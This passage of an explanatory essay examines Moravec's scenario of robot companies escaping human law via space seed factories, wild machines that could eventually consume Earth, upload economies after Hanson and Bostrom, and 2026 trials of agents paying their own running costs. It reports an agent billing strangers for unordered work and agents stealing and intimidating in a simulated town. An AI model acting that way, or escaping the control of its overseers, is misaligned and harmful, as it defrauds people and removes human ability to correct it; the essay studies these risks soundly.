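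*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people as permanently disempowered only when they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People routinely delegate decisions without losing power, because they can change the rules or take the decisions back. To keep their power in Moravec's system, voters would have to be able to raise taxes against the companies' wishes and collect the money. They could do so formally, but Moravec wanted to buy the necessary force from other robot companies, which would also have to pay the higher tax. If the companies' built-in obedience failed, voters would therefore have no independent means of enforcement.

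### Contented servants

The arrangement also requires machines more intelligent than people to accept having no vote. Moravec thought there should be "few qualms" about keeping them in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans inherit needs that conflict with the role, but that engineers can build a robot to enjoy it. He mentioned worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as examples from nature. They show that a creature can be strongly motivated to serve others, but not that it is right to design one to do so.

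According to IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, the philosopher Steve Petersen holds that robots could be persons in the full moral sense and that it could still be ethical to design them as dedicated servants. He does not defend slavery, since the robots would not be forced to work against their wishes. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that loves doing laundry. It can't easily complain that the engineer should have given it other desires, since a robot with completely different desires would arguably have been someone else. On this view, it is hard to identify anyone the engineer has harmed.

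Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that designing willing servants with moral status would violate their autonomy. The paper considers AI systems that are about as sophisticated as humans but desire only things related to their service. The laundry robot may be happy, but someone else fixed the purpose of its life for their own convenience. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want AI systems of this kind to be free to explore other values. They especially fear that people will build them to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Moravec's companies come close to this, since he wanted them to be "happy to die" to remain within the law.

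The objection does not apply if the machines have no moral status, but Moravec could not easily use that defence. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, and parents would seriously wrong a child by raising it to want only to serve them. However, the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend would endanger the pension. A company free to adopt other values might stop wanting to pay tax, and if machines that could copy themselves had the vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.

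Engineers might avoid the dilemma by building servants without feelings or wishes, if they could tell which machines had them. But customers might not choose such servants. Moravec told Platt that people would want a robot that claimed to be conscious and seemed to understand them.

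## Expansion into space and the machines beyond human law

Moravec wanted to build laws into robot companies, but voters would have to keep correcting those laws, and they can correct only the machines they can reach. He expected companies to send some machines into space, beyond voters' reach, for ordinary business reasons. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he calls machines that stay under human constraint "tame" and the rest "wild", and writes that the future belongs to the wild ones.

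### Why companies would leave Earth

Robots in space need very little of the air, water, warmth and shielding that humans need. In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec compared the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon for $40 billion, with the Viking programme, which landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. The Viking landers worked for years, and he thought landers as capable as people would have taught scientists far more than Apollo did. Vacuum suits many machines because nothing rusts in it and no clouds block the sunlight. Its main drawback for computers is that no air carries their heat away, so they need large radiators.

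In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec describes two more pressures that push companies into space. Voters heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth, and customers keep demanding new products, which forces companies into ever bigger research projects. In space, a company can build enormous computers, create extreme physical conditions, and isolate dangerous organisms, all at modest cost, and radio the results home. Moravec also expected cheap ways to move goods between Earth and space. He told Blair that he had worked out the mathematics for one of them, a new version of the skyhook, a long orbiting cable that would lift cargo.

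The taxes and safety rules that protect people on Earth therefore help drive the machines away. A community that tightened its rules would have fewer accidents nearby, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to work where nobody could inspect them.

### Data centres in orbit

In 2025 and 2026 several companies planned to put AI computers in orbit, for reasons that partly match Moravec's. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, saying that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. In February 2026 Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, with his rocket company, SpaceX. DFJ Growth's *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity's Future* quotes him as saying that power sources on Earth cannot meet AI's demand for electricity without hardship for communities and the environment. According to Fortune (2026), he also predicted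 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

*Orbital data centers?*, an analysis in the trade publication DCD, suggests that strategic priorities may be adding to demand. In October 2026 DCD reported that a Virginia senator had proposed a three-year, statewide moratorium on data centres, which would give companies another reason to look elsewhere.

Google is still experimenting with satellite data centres. It launched a test satellite on 1 October 2026 for a year of trials, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (2026). In November it signed a launch deal with Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, according to Bonk's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (2026). Each satellite will have roughly as much computing power as one rack in an ordinary data centre, according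 to Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026).

SpaceX's plan is far larger. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised it to deploy up to a million satellites for a computing network called Starmind. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that the licence requires SpaceX to deploy all million by 2040, or nearly 200 a day. Each satellite measures 70 to 75 metres, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). The schedule alone is a reason for caution. Kiplinger's *Orbital Data Centers Are About To Be Put to the Test* also describes data centres in space as a long-term project with uncertain prospects.

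Moravec and these companies both cite sunlight and obstacles on Earth, but the companies are concerned with electricity supplies and the burden on communities, whereas Moravec had in mind taxes and research too dangerous to do near people. The companies' satellites will do the same computing as data centres on the ground, so cheaper power on Earth could remove the reason for launching them. The satellites also cannot repair or copy themselves. If SpaceX failed and nobody took over, the lowest ones, 500 kilometres up, would fall back into the atmosphere within years.

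Musk's plans for the Moon come closer to Moravec's scenario. According to Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*, he proposes factories that make satellites from lunar materials and an electromagnetic launcher to send them into deep space. He mentions 500 to 1,000 terawatts' worth of AI satellites a year. Ellery (2025) estimates in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so the satellites made in one year would need 25 to 50 times as much power as the whole world uses now. Musk also expects orbital data centres to pay for "self-growing bases" on the Moon.

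### Seed factories

A base that grows by itself needs a seed factory, a small automated plant that uses local materials and energy to build more machinery, including copies of itself. In the design Moravec described in 1978, solar-powered robots find ore on an asteroid and carry it to processing plants, which need no walls or roof. Other robots make components from the resulting metals, semiconductors and plastics, assemble them into more robots and plants, and recycle whatever breaks. The system grows exponentially as long as it builds machines faster than they wear out. Its owner could become very rich by selling a small part of the output.

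Two years later, a NASA summer study examined the engineering. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon that uses only local resources. The factory could duplicate itself in a year, according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024).

The main difficulty is closure, the factory's ability to supply every material, part and assembly technique it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts. It picks out the right pieces, joins them into a copy of itself, and copies its instructions into the new machine. His example shows that a machine can reproduce, but this one depends on parts that someone else has supplied. Freitas and Gilbreath's team considered the extreme case, in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

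*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes approaching closure gradually. People would land about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years and at first operate it remotely. The early machines would make only some of their own parts, and later ones would make more, until the industry needed nothing from Earth and could spread to the asteroids. By then it might have anything from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Nobody had built such an industry by December 2026.

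The last few imports are easy to overlook. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns that an account of closure must include high-purity chemicals, process gases, electrodes and the standards used to check measurements. It also compares the mass a plant saves with the mass people must keep sending it. In an example with invented numbers, a plant and its power supply weigh 100 tonnes and need 10 tonnes of spares a year. Each year the plant uses 10 tonnes of imported chemicals to make 50 tonnes of goods that would otherwise come from Earth. This saves 30 tonnes a year, so the total saved exceeds the mass of the plant and its power supply after a little over three years.

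A company could be content with that plant, but the plant would stop working soon after the company stopped operating. This is a problem for Moravec's scenario, because a company that wants one research station has little reason to pay for complete closure. Rapid growth would give it more reason. If every new 1,000-tonne factory needs 1 percent of its mass from Earth, the first copy needs only 10 tonnes. After twenty doublings there are about a million factories, and the next round of copies needs about 10 million tonnes from Earth.

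Intelligence makes closure harder still. Ellery argues that closure favours simple technology over sophisticated technology, and suggests that a probe could build nuclear reactors on the Moon modelled on Magnox, a British design from the 1950s. But Moravec's wild machines are superintelligent, and advanced chips are among the hardest things to make without Earth's network of suppliers. A clever factory might therefore still depend on chips from Earth when a simpler one could survive alone. A superintelligent research division could perhaps work out how to make its own chips, if its stores lasted long enough.

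### When the parent company fails

In Moravec's scenario, the research division outlives its bankrupt parent company. It would probably be on one of thousands of unremarkable asteroids, since the Moon may be off limits to anyone who would change its appearance. The division still has its built-in laws, but far from people and taxes it rarely encounters situations where they apply. As it redesigns itself without guidance from voters, the laws matter less and less.

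Bankruptcy alone would not necessarily free the division, because creditors would want to sell it. When the satellite telephone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, its backer Motorola prepared to burn up the satellites in the atmosphere, but investors bought the system, which had cost about $5 billion, for $25 million. A division that still obeyed the law would presumably accept a new owner. It would become an orphan only if nobody wanted it, or if it had already changed enough to refuse.

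Governments also have legal authority in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes them responsible for their companies' activities there and requires them to supervise those activities. The FCC's approval of Starmind includes spectrum restrictions, safeguards against interference and deployment deadlines, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. A government can enforce such conditions because the company has offices, launch sites and customers on Earth. An orphaned division has none of these. A radio message takes from about ten minutes to over half an hour to reach the asteroid belt, and a spacecraft takes months or years.

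One precaution would be to require every seed factory to import some essential part, so that any division that lost contact with Earth would eventually stop. This would cost little while factories were few, but the rule would have to work almost every time. If one factory in a thousand escaped it and multiplied, doubling in number every year while the number of other factories stayed the same, its descendants would outnumber the rest after ten years.

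### The two kinds of Ex

Moravec called a being in space outside human law an Ex. One kind is an ex-company, an orphaned company division. The other is an ex-human, someone who has given up their rights on Earth, in return for a payment, to exceed voters' limits on human enhancement. Moravec's own laws create ex-humans, so their existence doesn't depend on an accident. Unlike ex-companies, they start without any built-in law. Moravec expected the difference between the two kinds to fade as they exchanged designs.

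Moravec expected an ecology to develop as Exes specialised. Some would defend territory near a planet, close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others would leave for nearby stars. Small Exes would merge into larger ones, while large ones would divide or send out seed colonies. Parasites would evolve, many from parts of larger beings. He compared this to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures might be as large as planets. He thought they would occasionally destroy one another but would settle most conflicts through surrender, compromise, joint ventures or mergers.

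An Ex that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", as Moravec put it. A stronger neighbour takes its matter and energy and reorganises its useful thoughts to serve other goals. Moravec warned that this could be the usual fate of people who waited too long to leave Earth. If established Exes double their resources every year, someone who leaves ten years late with the same starting payment faces neighbours a thousand times richer.

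The passage disturbed some of Moravec's natural audience. When a member of a mailing list doubted that he had written anything so frightening, another bought a new copy of *Robot* and typed out the lines. They compare departing ex-humans to newly hatched turtles scrambling towards the sea under hungry birds (Fehlinger 2001, in *Re*). Some ex-humans spend their severance pay on fast starships and hope to be too small to chase, while others negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance. Even the starships may offer only a temporary escape, because in an excerpt from Moravec's draft that Blair published, an expanding cyberspace later absorbs "early Exes in outbound starships".

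Moravec presents leaving Earth as a machine's free choice. A machine that leaves is free of human law, but it also gives up a law that would have stopped a stronger neighbour from taking it apart.

### How long the free matter would last

Exponential growth would leave Exes short of room. For example, if a 1,000-tonne factory landed in the asteroid belt and the total mass of factories doubled every year, the factories would match the belt's mass in about 51 years. The belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> tonnes, or 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> times that of the first factory, and 2<sup>51</sup> is about 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup>. After thirty years the factories would still have used less than a millionth of the belt, so the shortage would arrive with little warning.

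The size of the seed has little effect on the result. Starting with 100 tonnes adds a little over three years. If a tenth of the factories' mass wears out each year, so that the total grows 1.9-fold instead of doubling, the process takes about 55 years. The speed of copying matters much more, since the process would take about five centuries if the factories doubled only every ten years. Real factories would probably be slower than in this illustration, because robots would have to travel between asteroids and the sunlight there is only about a seventh as strong as near Earth.

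Beyond the solar system, travel limits growth. If machines spread in every direction at a fixed top speed *v*, after *t* years they have reached a sphere with volume

*V* = (4/3)π(*vt*)<sup>3</sup>

The volume grows with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is 3/*t*. That is 10 percent after 30 years, 1 percent after 300 and 0.1 percent after 3,000. Faster ships reach more territory, but they do not change the growth rate at any given date. The formula assumes that matter is evenly spread, but our galaxy is a disc. Once machines had filled its thickness, they could spread only outwards, and growth would slow to about 2/*t*.

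After 300 years of expansion, machines that could double their numbers in one year would need another 78 years to double their territory. Only about 1 percent of that territory would lie within a year's travel of the edge. Almost every Ex would be surrounded by others, with no unclaimed matter to move into. Moravec told Blair that the machines at the edge would be like frontiersmen and those inside like white-collar workers.

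An Ex in the interior can still grow by taking a neighbour's matter or by using its own better. If it finds a way to do the same calculations with half the matter, it gains as much capacity as it would from doubling its territory, without having to fight. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) compares this to the miniaturisation that made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Exes still have an incentive to seize matter, but one that uses its matter well is also harder to defeat. Competition therefore increasingly favours better thinking, and machines that once mined asteroids become computers whose inhabitants live as software.

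### Whether Earth stays safe

Moravec suggested that voters could expand the "police" clauses in corporate law so that lawful companies would defend Earth against threats from space. But he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's economy. If the defenders start with a thousand times as much industry and grow by 10 percent a year, wild machines that double every year overtake them in less than twelve years. The defenders could keep up by building their own seed factories in space, but voters would have to control those factories from just as far away.

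Earth would be an obvious source of material. It has about 2,500 times the mass of the asteroid belt, yet in the illustration the factories would match Earth's mass just eleven years after matching the belt's. Exes would probably use asteroids and small moons first, because lifting matter out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy, but this would only delay the danger.

The Exes might also choose to leave Earth alone. It contains only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets, so they would lose little by sparing it, and Moravec thought that many Exes would keep decent principles in their constitutions, the core rules that they rarely change. But Earth would be safe only if every Ex capable of taking it refrained, or if others were able and willing to stop any that tried. In the lines that Fehlinger copied from a section called "Coddling Earth", Moravec wrote that "the genteel earthling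 lifestyle cannot last forever" and that something from the Ex ecology would eventually "come back to bite".

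## Competition among digital minds

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec imagined that once the machines in space had turned the matter around them into computers, they would compete for memory and computing time instead of asteroids. Programs for chess, mathematics, engineering, art and business would have become at least as clever as people. They would live alongside uploaded humans, and everyone would have to sell something to pay for the computing they ran on.

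Some of these minds convert raw matter into new computers, their equivalent of manual labour. Others design better hardware, write programs that customers can add to their own minds, arrange deals for a commission, run banks, or make art that others buy for no practical reason. Successful minds grow, while those that earn too little either shrink and disappear or merge with another venture. Moravec compared them most closely to corporations, whose choices depend mainly on how much money they make.

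### How much room there is

Minds with a whole solar system to share might seem to have no need to compete. Moravec allowed 10<sup>15</sup> bits for a human brain and a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> bits per person and 10<sup>24</sup> for a city of a million. By his count the solar system contains about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, it would have room for

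10<sup>54</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>24</sup> bits per city = 10<sup>30</sup> cities

The arithmetic is right up to this point, but with 10<sup>11</sup> stars in a galaxy and 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies, the visible universe would hold 10<sup>52</sup> cities, not the 10<sup>51</sup> Moravec wrote. The slip doesn't affect his argument. A more important problem is that nearly all the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, so his figure for the solar system requires taking the Sun apart. The planets alone have about 10<sup>54</sup> atoms, enough for 10<sup>28</sup> cities. He also counted only storage. A stored mind thinks only while a computer runs it, which also takes energy.

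Even 10<sup>30</sup> cities, which together hold 10<sup>36</sup> people, could fill up quickly. A population that starts with a single upload reaches 10<sup>36</sup> after about 120 doublings, which takes a little over two years at one doubling a week. Nobody could build computers that fast, so minds that copied themselves freely would soon be competing for the computers that existed.

Faster thinking would also divide the competition into regions. A signal from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth's orbit, which would feel like almost six days to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one. Minds would therefore deal mostly with their neighbours, and an inefficient one might last for a while in a remote market.

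### How an uploaded person stops being human

Moravec thought a human would do badly in this economy, like someone in a heavy diving suit among dolphins. An AI works on data directly, but an upload has to see it as something familiar, with accounts appearing as coins and files as books or treasure chests. The upload pays for the computing that produces these images and for the part of the mind that interprets them. By Moravec's figures, a simulated body and its surroundings take up 99.9 percent of an upload's memory.

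His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Every mind in cyberspace has to earn the memory and computing time it uses.
2. An uploaded human uses more of both than an AI that does the same work.
3. Uploads therefore have an economic incentive to drop the simulated body and keep only those sensations they would notice.
4. They remain at a disadvantage, so they are tempted to replace their inner mental processes, bit by bit, with programs they buy from AIs.
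5. A mind that has replaced all of them is no longer human.
6. Cyberspace will therefore be full of minds that are not human.

Moravec's wording becomes firmer as he goes along. Uploads "may feel" an incentive to drop the body and "might then be tempted" to change their thinking, but then he says that "one way or another" cyberspace will be teeming with unhuman superminds. That conclusion would be true even without uploads, since the AIs were there from the start, so it does not show that uploads have to become like them. Between the fourth premise and the conclusion, Moravec turns the incentive into a necessity. This requires two assumptions he did not defend, that competition eliminates everyone who spends more than the work requires and that uploads have no income besides their wages.

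Moravec mentioned one exception, a few humans who make a living from human-flavoured art. Property is a more important one. Suppose it costs $1 a day to run a stripped-down mind and $1,000 to run an upload with a body, and competition has pushed the pay for a day's work down to $1. An upload who lives on wages has to give up the body, but one whose investments bring in another $999 a day can keep it and hire AIs to do the work. Uploads could also economise by sharing surroundings. Moravec gave each upload its own, but a million people in one city could look at the same streets.

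Uploads that own property are safe only as long as they can keep it, as with landowners on Earth. Whether they can depends on law and force, and the computing power needed to simulate a body does not settle that.

Moravec describes one more place for human beings in cyberspace, in simulations of the past that superminds might run. He thought the simulated people would be as alive there as anywhere, and he expected so many replays of human history that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of them. Some supermind would have to supply the memory. A simulation of eight billion people would need about 10<sup>28</sup> bits, less than a trillion-trillionth of the solar system's memory, so a supermind with a mild interest in history could spare it. However, Moravec does not show that superminds would have that interest, and his "almost certainly" depends on replays far outnumbering originals.

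### Parasites and borrowed memories

Minds could also obtain computing without paying for it. In "Wildlife", a chapter of *Mind Children*, Moravec treated the computer viruses of the 1980s as the beginnings of a software ecology and expected parasites to trouble future minds too. A software parasite copies itself using somebody else's memory and computing time, which is a considerable advantage in an economy where every mind has to cover its costs.

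The ecologist Thomas Ray watched parasites evolve in Tierra, a computer world he started running in 1990. He put in a self-copying program 80 instructions long and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time, while random errors occasionally changed their code. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites multiplied faster because they were shorter, but they could not reproduce without hosts, so they declined when hosts became scarce. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by programs that captured the parasites' processor time.

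Unlike the programs in Tierra, an intelligent mind could inspect a program before running it. But parasites could easily infect minds that buy mental processes from one another. A purchased skill might contain a hidden instruction to recommend the skill to friends, or to pay its author a little money every day. A mind could stay safe by installing nothing, but it would miss every improvement, and checking everything would take resources. Fear of infection would therefore give uploads a reason to keep their own slow mental processes, which works against the replacement that Moravec predicted.

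Moravec also expected uploads to exchange their memories for better ones. In *After Life*, he suggested labelling each memory with the body it happened in, to avoid confusion. No mind would have room for everything civilisation knows, so each would have to choose what to carry. He compared the result to a sexually reproducing population, in which every organism is a temporary bundle of genes.

When minds can trade skills and memories, it is hard to say who is competing. If a mind sells its skill at physics to a thousand others and then goes bankrupt, the mind has lost, but its skill has spread. If an upload swaps all its memories and talents for others and keeps only its name and bank account, whether it has survived or handed its property to a stranger depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

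This also weakens the incentive Moravec relied on. An upload close to bankruptcy might reasonably give up its sense of smell, and later a slow way of doing arithmetic. But an upload that could foresee the whole series of trades might refuse the first one, because the savings would go to a mind it did not care about. Whether competition would reshape even the core principles in a mind's constitution is a separate question.

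### Hanson's upload economy

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), two years after *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Robin Hanson worked out a version of this economy in which minds cannot be taken apart. He thanked Moravec for comments on a draft but started from the opposite technical assumption, that scientists would learn to copy a brain before they could design a human-level AI. They would move the mind to a computer without understanding how it worked, much as programmers can move software to a new machine without rewriting it.

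Hanson's uploads therefore remain recognisably human. Many also keep bodies, because much of the world's work is still physical. He calculated that an upload 7 millimetres tall, running on 16 watts of power, could think and move about 260 times faster than an ordinary person.

The economic trouble comes from copying. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who does not mind whether there are more people like her. She agrees to be copied if the copy's life would be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or training, so it can start work at once and repay the cost of its computer from its wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer earns $100 a day, a copy costs $10 a day to run, and she considers life worth living on $20 a day, including running costs. While lawyers earn more than $20, she can keep borrowing to make copies. If an equally good lawyer is content with $12, his copies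 take over the market at that wage. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

People who disliked copying could not stop uploads from multiplying by refusing to copy themselves, because a few willing uploads would be enough. Hanson expected selection to change what uploads value, since those who want to live even when life is hard or short would make up a growing share of the population. Lenders would speed up this change by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values.

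He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves just because they liked company would lose out in the long run to those who invested well, including in useful leisure. But luxuries that did not pay for themselves would disappear, and so would much of the fear of death. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture and regard the copy's probable end as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

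Wealth can grow while wages fall. If one lawyer who earns $100 a day is replaced by a thousand who each earn $20 a day, total pay rises to $20,000 a day, and much of it goes to whoever owns the computers and made the loans. Hanson concluded that ordinary people with varied investments could stop working and still get richer. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, and thought delay would make the change more sudden because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. He also played down the danger that uploads would seize human property, arguing by analogy that short people could in theory kill all the tall ones tonight, but are deterred because they have tall friends and know that some other group might be next.

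Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). A review at Econlib (2016) accepted his assumptions about the technology but complained that his reasoning was not rigorous. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. The main mechanism could still be right even if most of the details were wrong.

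The mechanism depends on free copying. Governments could limit the number of copies, but Hanson expected uploads to appear elsewhere if there was no worldwide agreement, and hidden copying to continue even if there was. A family of copies could also limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, but only if no other family could do the same work.

A bigger problem is that AI came first. By December 2026 it could do a good deal of skilled work, and nobody had uploaded a human being. Part of the argument also applies to AI, because another copy of a program costs only the computing it uses, and competition can drive the price of its work down towards that cost. But the company that owns the program decides what to charge and does not have to find a worker willing to live on very little, so Hanson's reason for expecting such workers to multiply no longer applies.

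Hanson also thought his scenario would end when people learned to merge minds or split off parts of them. His analysis of wages therefore covers roughly the period before the mixing of memories that Moravec described.

### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considered what would happen after that point. In his scenario, uploads first pay a specialist company to do their arithmetic, then hire a language module to put their thoughts into words, and finally hire an executive module to run their personal affairs. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose out over time to more efficient competitors.

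Moravec had described nearly the same process, and Bostrom cites both of his books on the future ecology of minds. Bostrom was more worried about whether the resulting minds would be conscious. A corporation can be complex and successful without feeling anything, and a network of mental modules might be like that too. If all the winners were like that, the world could be immensely rich but contain nobody who benefited. Bostrom called this an uninhabited society. Moravec had little reason to share this worry, because he was willing to attribute consciousness to very simple programs. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he wrote that the consciousness of an ordinary chess program is "pure chess". Much of their disagreement about the value of this future is about whether such programs are conscious.

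In Bostrom's other scenario, the winners are conscious but do nothing except repetitive work. People enjoy jokes, music, sport and friendship because of inclinations that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce but may not keep doing so. These pleasures might last as displays, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can sustain. Bostrom doubted this, because minds that reproduce by copying have no need for courtship, and an auditor could inspect a mind's abilities directly. Some displays are not worth preserving anyway, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

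He did not think evolution's record was reassuring either. Even if life on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose had died out before producing intelligent beings, every intelligent observer would still live on a planet where things had gone well. We can therefore infer little about the odds from past success on Earth.

Minds that enjoy their lives can lose the competition without dying out. One group might reinvest everything and grow its wealth by 10 percent a year, while an equally wealthy group spends a little on pleasure and grows its wealth by 9 percent. After a century the second group would be more than 5,000 times richer, but its share of their combined wealth would have fallen from half to about 29 percent. Bostrom regarded even this outcome as a disaster, because the first group would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. The second group would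 also be in growing danger of losing what it had.

Markets might not protect what people care about. A million people might all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each might leave the others to pay for them. Bostrom thought that banning the dangerous kinds of mind would not be enough, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure or outsource their thinking to get ahead. He proposed taxing outsourced minds and subsidising those that enjoy their lives. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and would eventually lose its influence or abandon the policy.

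Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution for long. A singleton is a world order with one top decision-making agency that can prevent unwanted competition. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. It could leave most of life alone as long as it could step in when something threatened its basic rules.

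Space would make this difficult, as it does for Moravec's voters. Bostrom proposed giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on. Moravec expected similar motives in robot companies to fade far from Earth. Bostrom answered that a singleton could wait to expand until its technology made defection extremely unlikely. This strategy would work only if nobody else was already expanding.

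Bostrom's scenarios depend on outsourcing being efficient, and it might not be. Companies do many jobs themselves because finding suppliers, agreeing contracts and checking the work would cost more than outsourcing saves. Mental modules would also have to fit together, and Bostrom accepted that the most efficient bundle might be about as complex as a human mind. Nobody knows whether such a bundle would be conscious, or whether a mind could lose consciousness and keep all its abilities.

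Uploads might also protect themselves without a singleton. Bostrom suggested a safety pact, in which an upload gives a trusted copy the power to undo any change that the original would not have approved beforehand. This could interrupt the gradual series of replacements that Moravec described, but it would require running a second mind from time to time. Minds that value pleasure could also postpone it and work as hard as everyone else while there was still territory to claim, although they would need some assurance that they could enjoy it later. If war broke out, some might join the winning alliance early and bargain for permanent protection.

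Bostrom conceded that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. An honest mistake could last just as long. If a singleton misjudged which machines were conscious, it would tax the wrong minds and subsidise machines that were not conscious, and no independent society would exist to do better. Bostrom claimed only that there was no good reason to be confident of avoiding his two bleak scenarios, not that either was likely.

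### Agents that have to pay their way

Several experiments in 2026 tested a modest part of these scenarios, whether an AI agent can earn what it costs to run. The condition is simple, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write it as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

The left side is the agent's expected income over some period, and the right side is its costs over the same period: running the AI model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. In April 2026 they found only limited evidence that agents could meet this condition for long. They mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that cost about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and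 that model would have had about $32 left for its other costs.

In a larger trial, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours they had sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. The lab paid about $2,800 for the models' computing, an average of $400 per agent. A typical agent would have gone bankrupt within the three days if it had paid its own bill.

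One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The lab cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. If even a few had, billing strangers would have been the most profitable business in the trial. Moravec's market would have the same problem if it rewarded income without checking its source.

In December 2026 newer models did no better at making a profit. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses, five each for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each had $1,000 and 77 hours, with no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the trial's 12 sales but lost about $203 per business. A business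 that did nothing would have ranked first because it would have lost no money. Few human founders make a profit in three days either, so the result mainly shows that these agents could not find paying customers quickly.

An established business with regular customers is easier to run. Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, and about a year later the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he did not think humans could do much better. But the machine had a captive market of office workers, and Petersson's company develops AI agents like the one running it.

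Some agents had to operate on a limited budget. In *Week 1*, the agent sami openlife describes starting with $600 in March 2026. Its software woke it every five minutes to look for tasks, and these checks found nothing to do but used up 85 percent of its budget. Sami was one of six agents with $600 each. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that the other five ran out of money and shut down, while Sami was still running after five months. At Dutch AI Agency, four agents shared a wallet containing €100 and were to stop when it was empty. The group later shrank to two, with a budget of €1 a day, which made the money last longer but did not bring in any income.

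In Emergence World, a simulated economy built by the New York company Emergence AI, agents needed a currency called ComputeCredits to stay alive. The company ran five identical towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports that the agents in the GPT town spent their time discussing how to cooperate, earned too little, and all died within seven days. All ten agents survived in both the Claude and Gemini towns, but the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed 683. Only three agents survived in a town that mixed models from four companies, where Claude agents began to steal and intimidate. The company ran each town only once, so chance could explain some of the differences, but the results from the mixed town suggest that an agent's conduct depends on its competitors as well as its design.

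Digital minds may trade with little prompting. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that needed energy to keep operating produced goods, exchanged resources and temporarily supported one another without being told to. They also negotiated over access to opportunities, which is similar to the bargaining Moravec imagined in cyberspace.

Outside simulations, at least one AI agent has been paid for its writing. In September 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, received an email from an agent that described itself as about 12 days old and sought freelance work to pay for its computing. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) recounts how he read about the email, became curious and commissioned an essay. He was paying partly for the novelty of the author. Hanson's reasoning suggests that if thousands of agents offered the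 same essay, its price would fall towards the cost of the computing needed to write it.

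## Whether self-designing minds would evolve by natural selection

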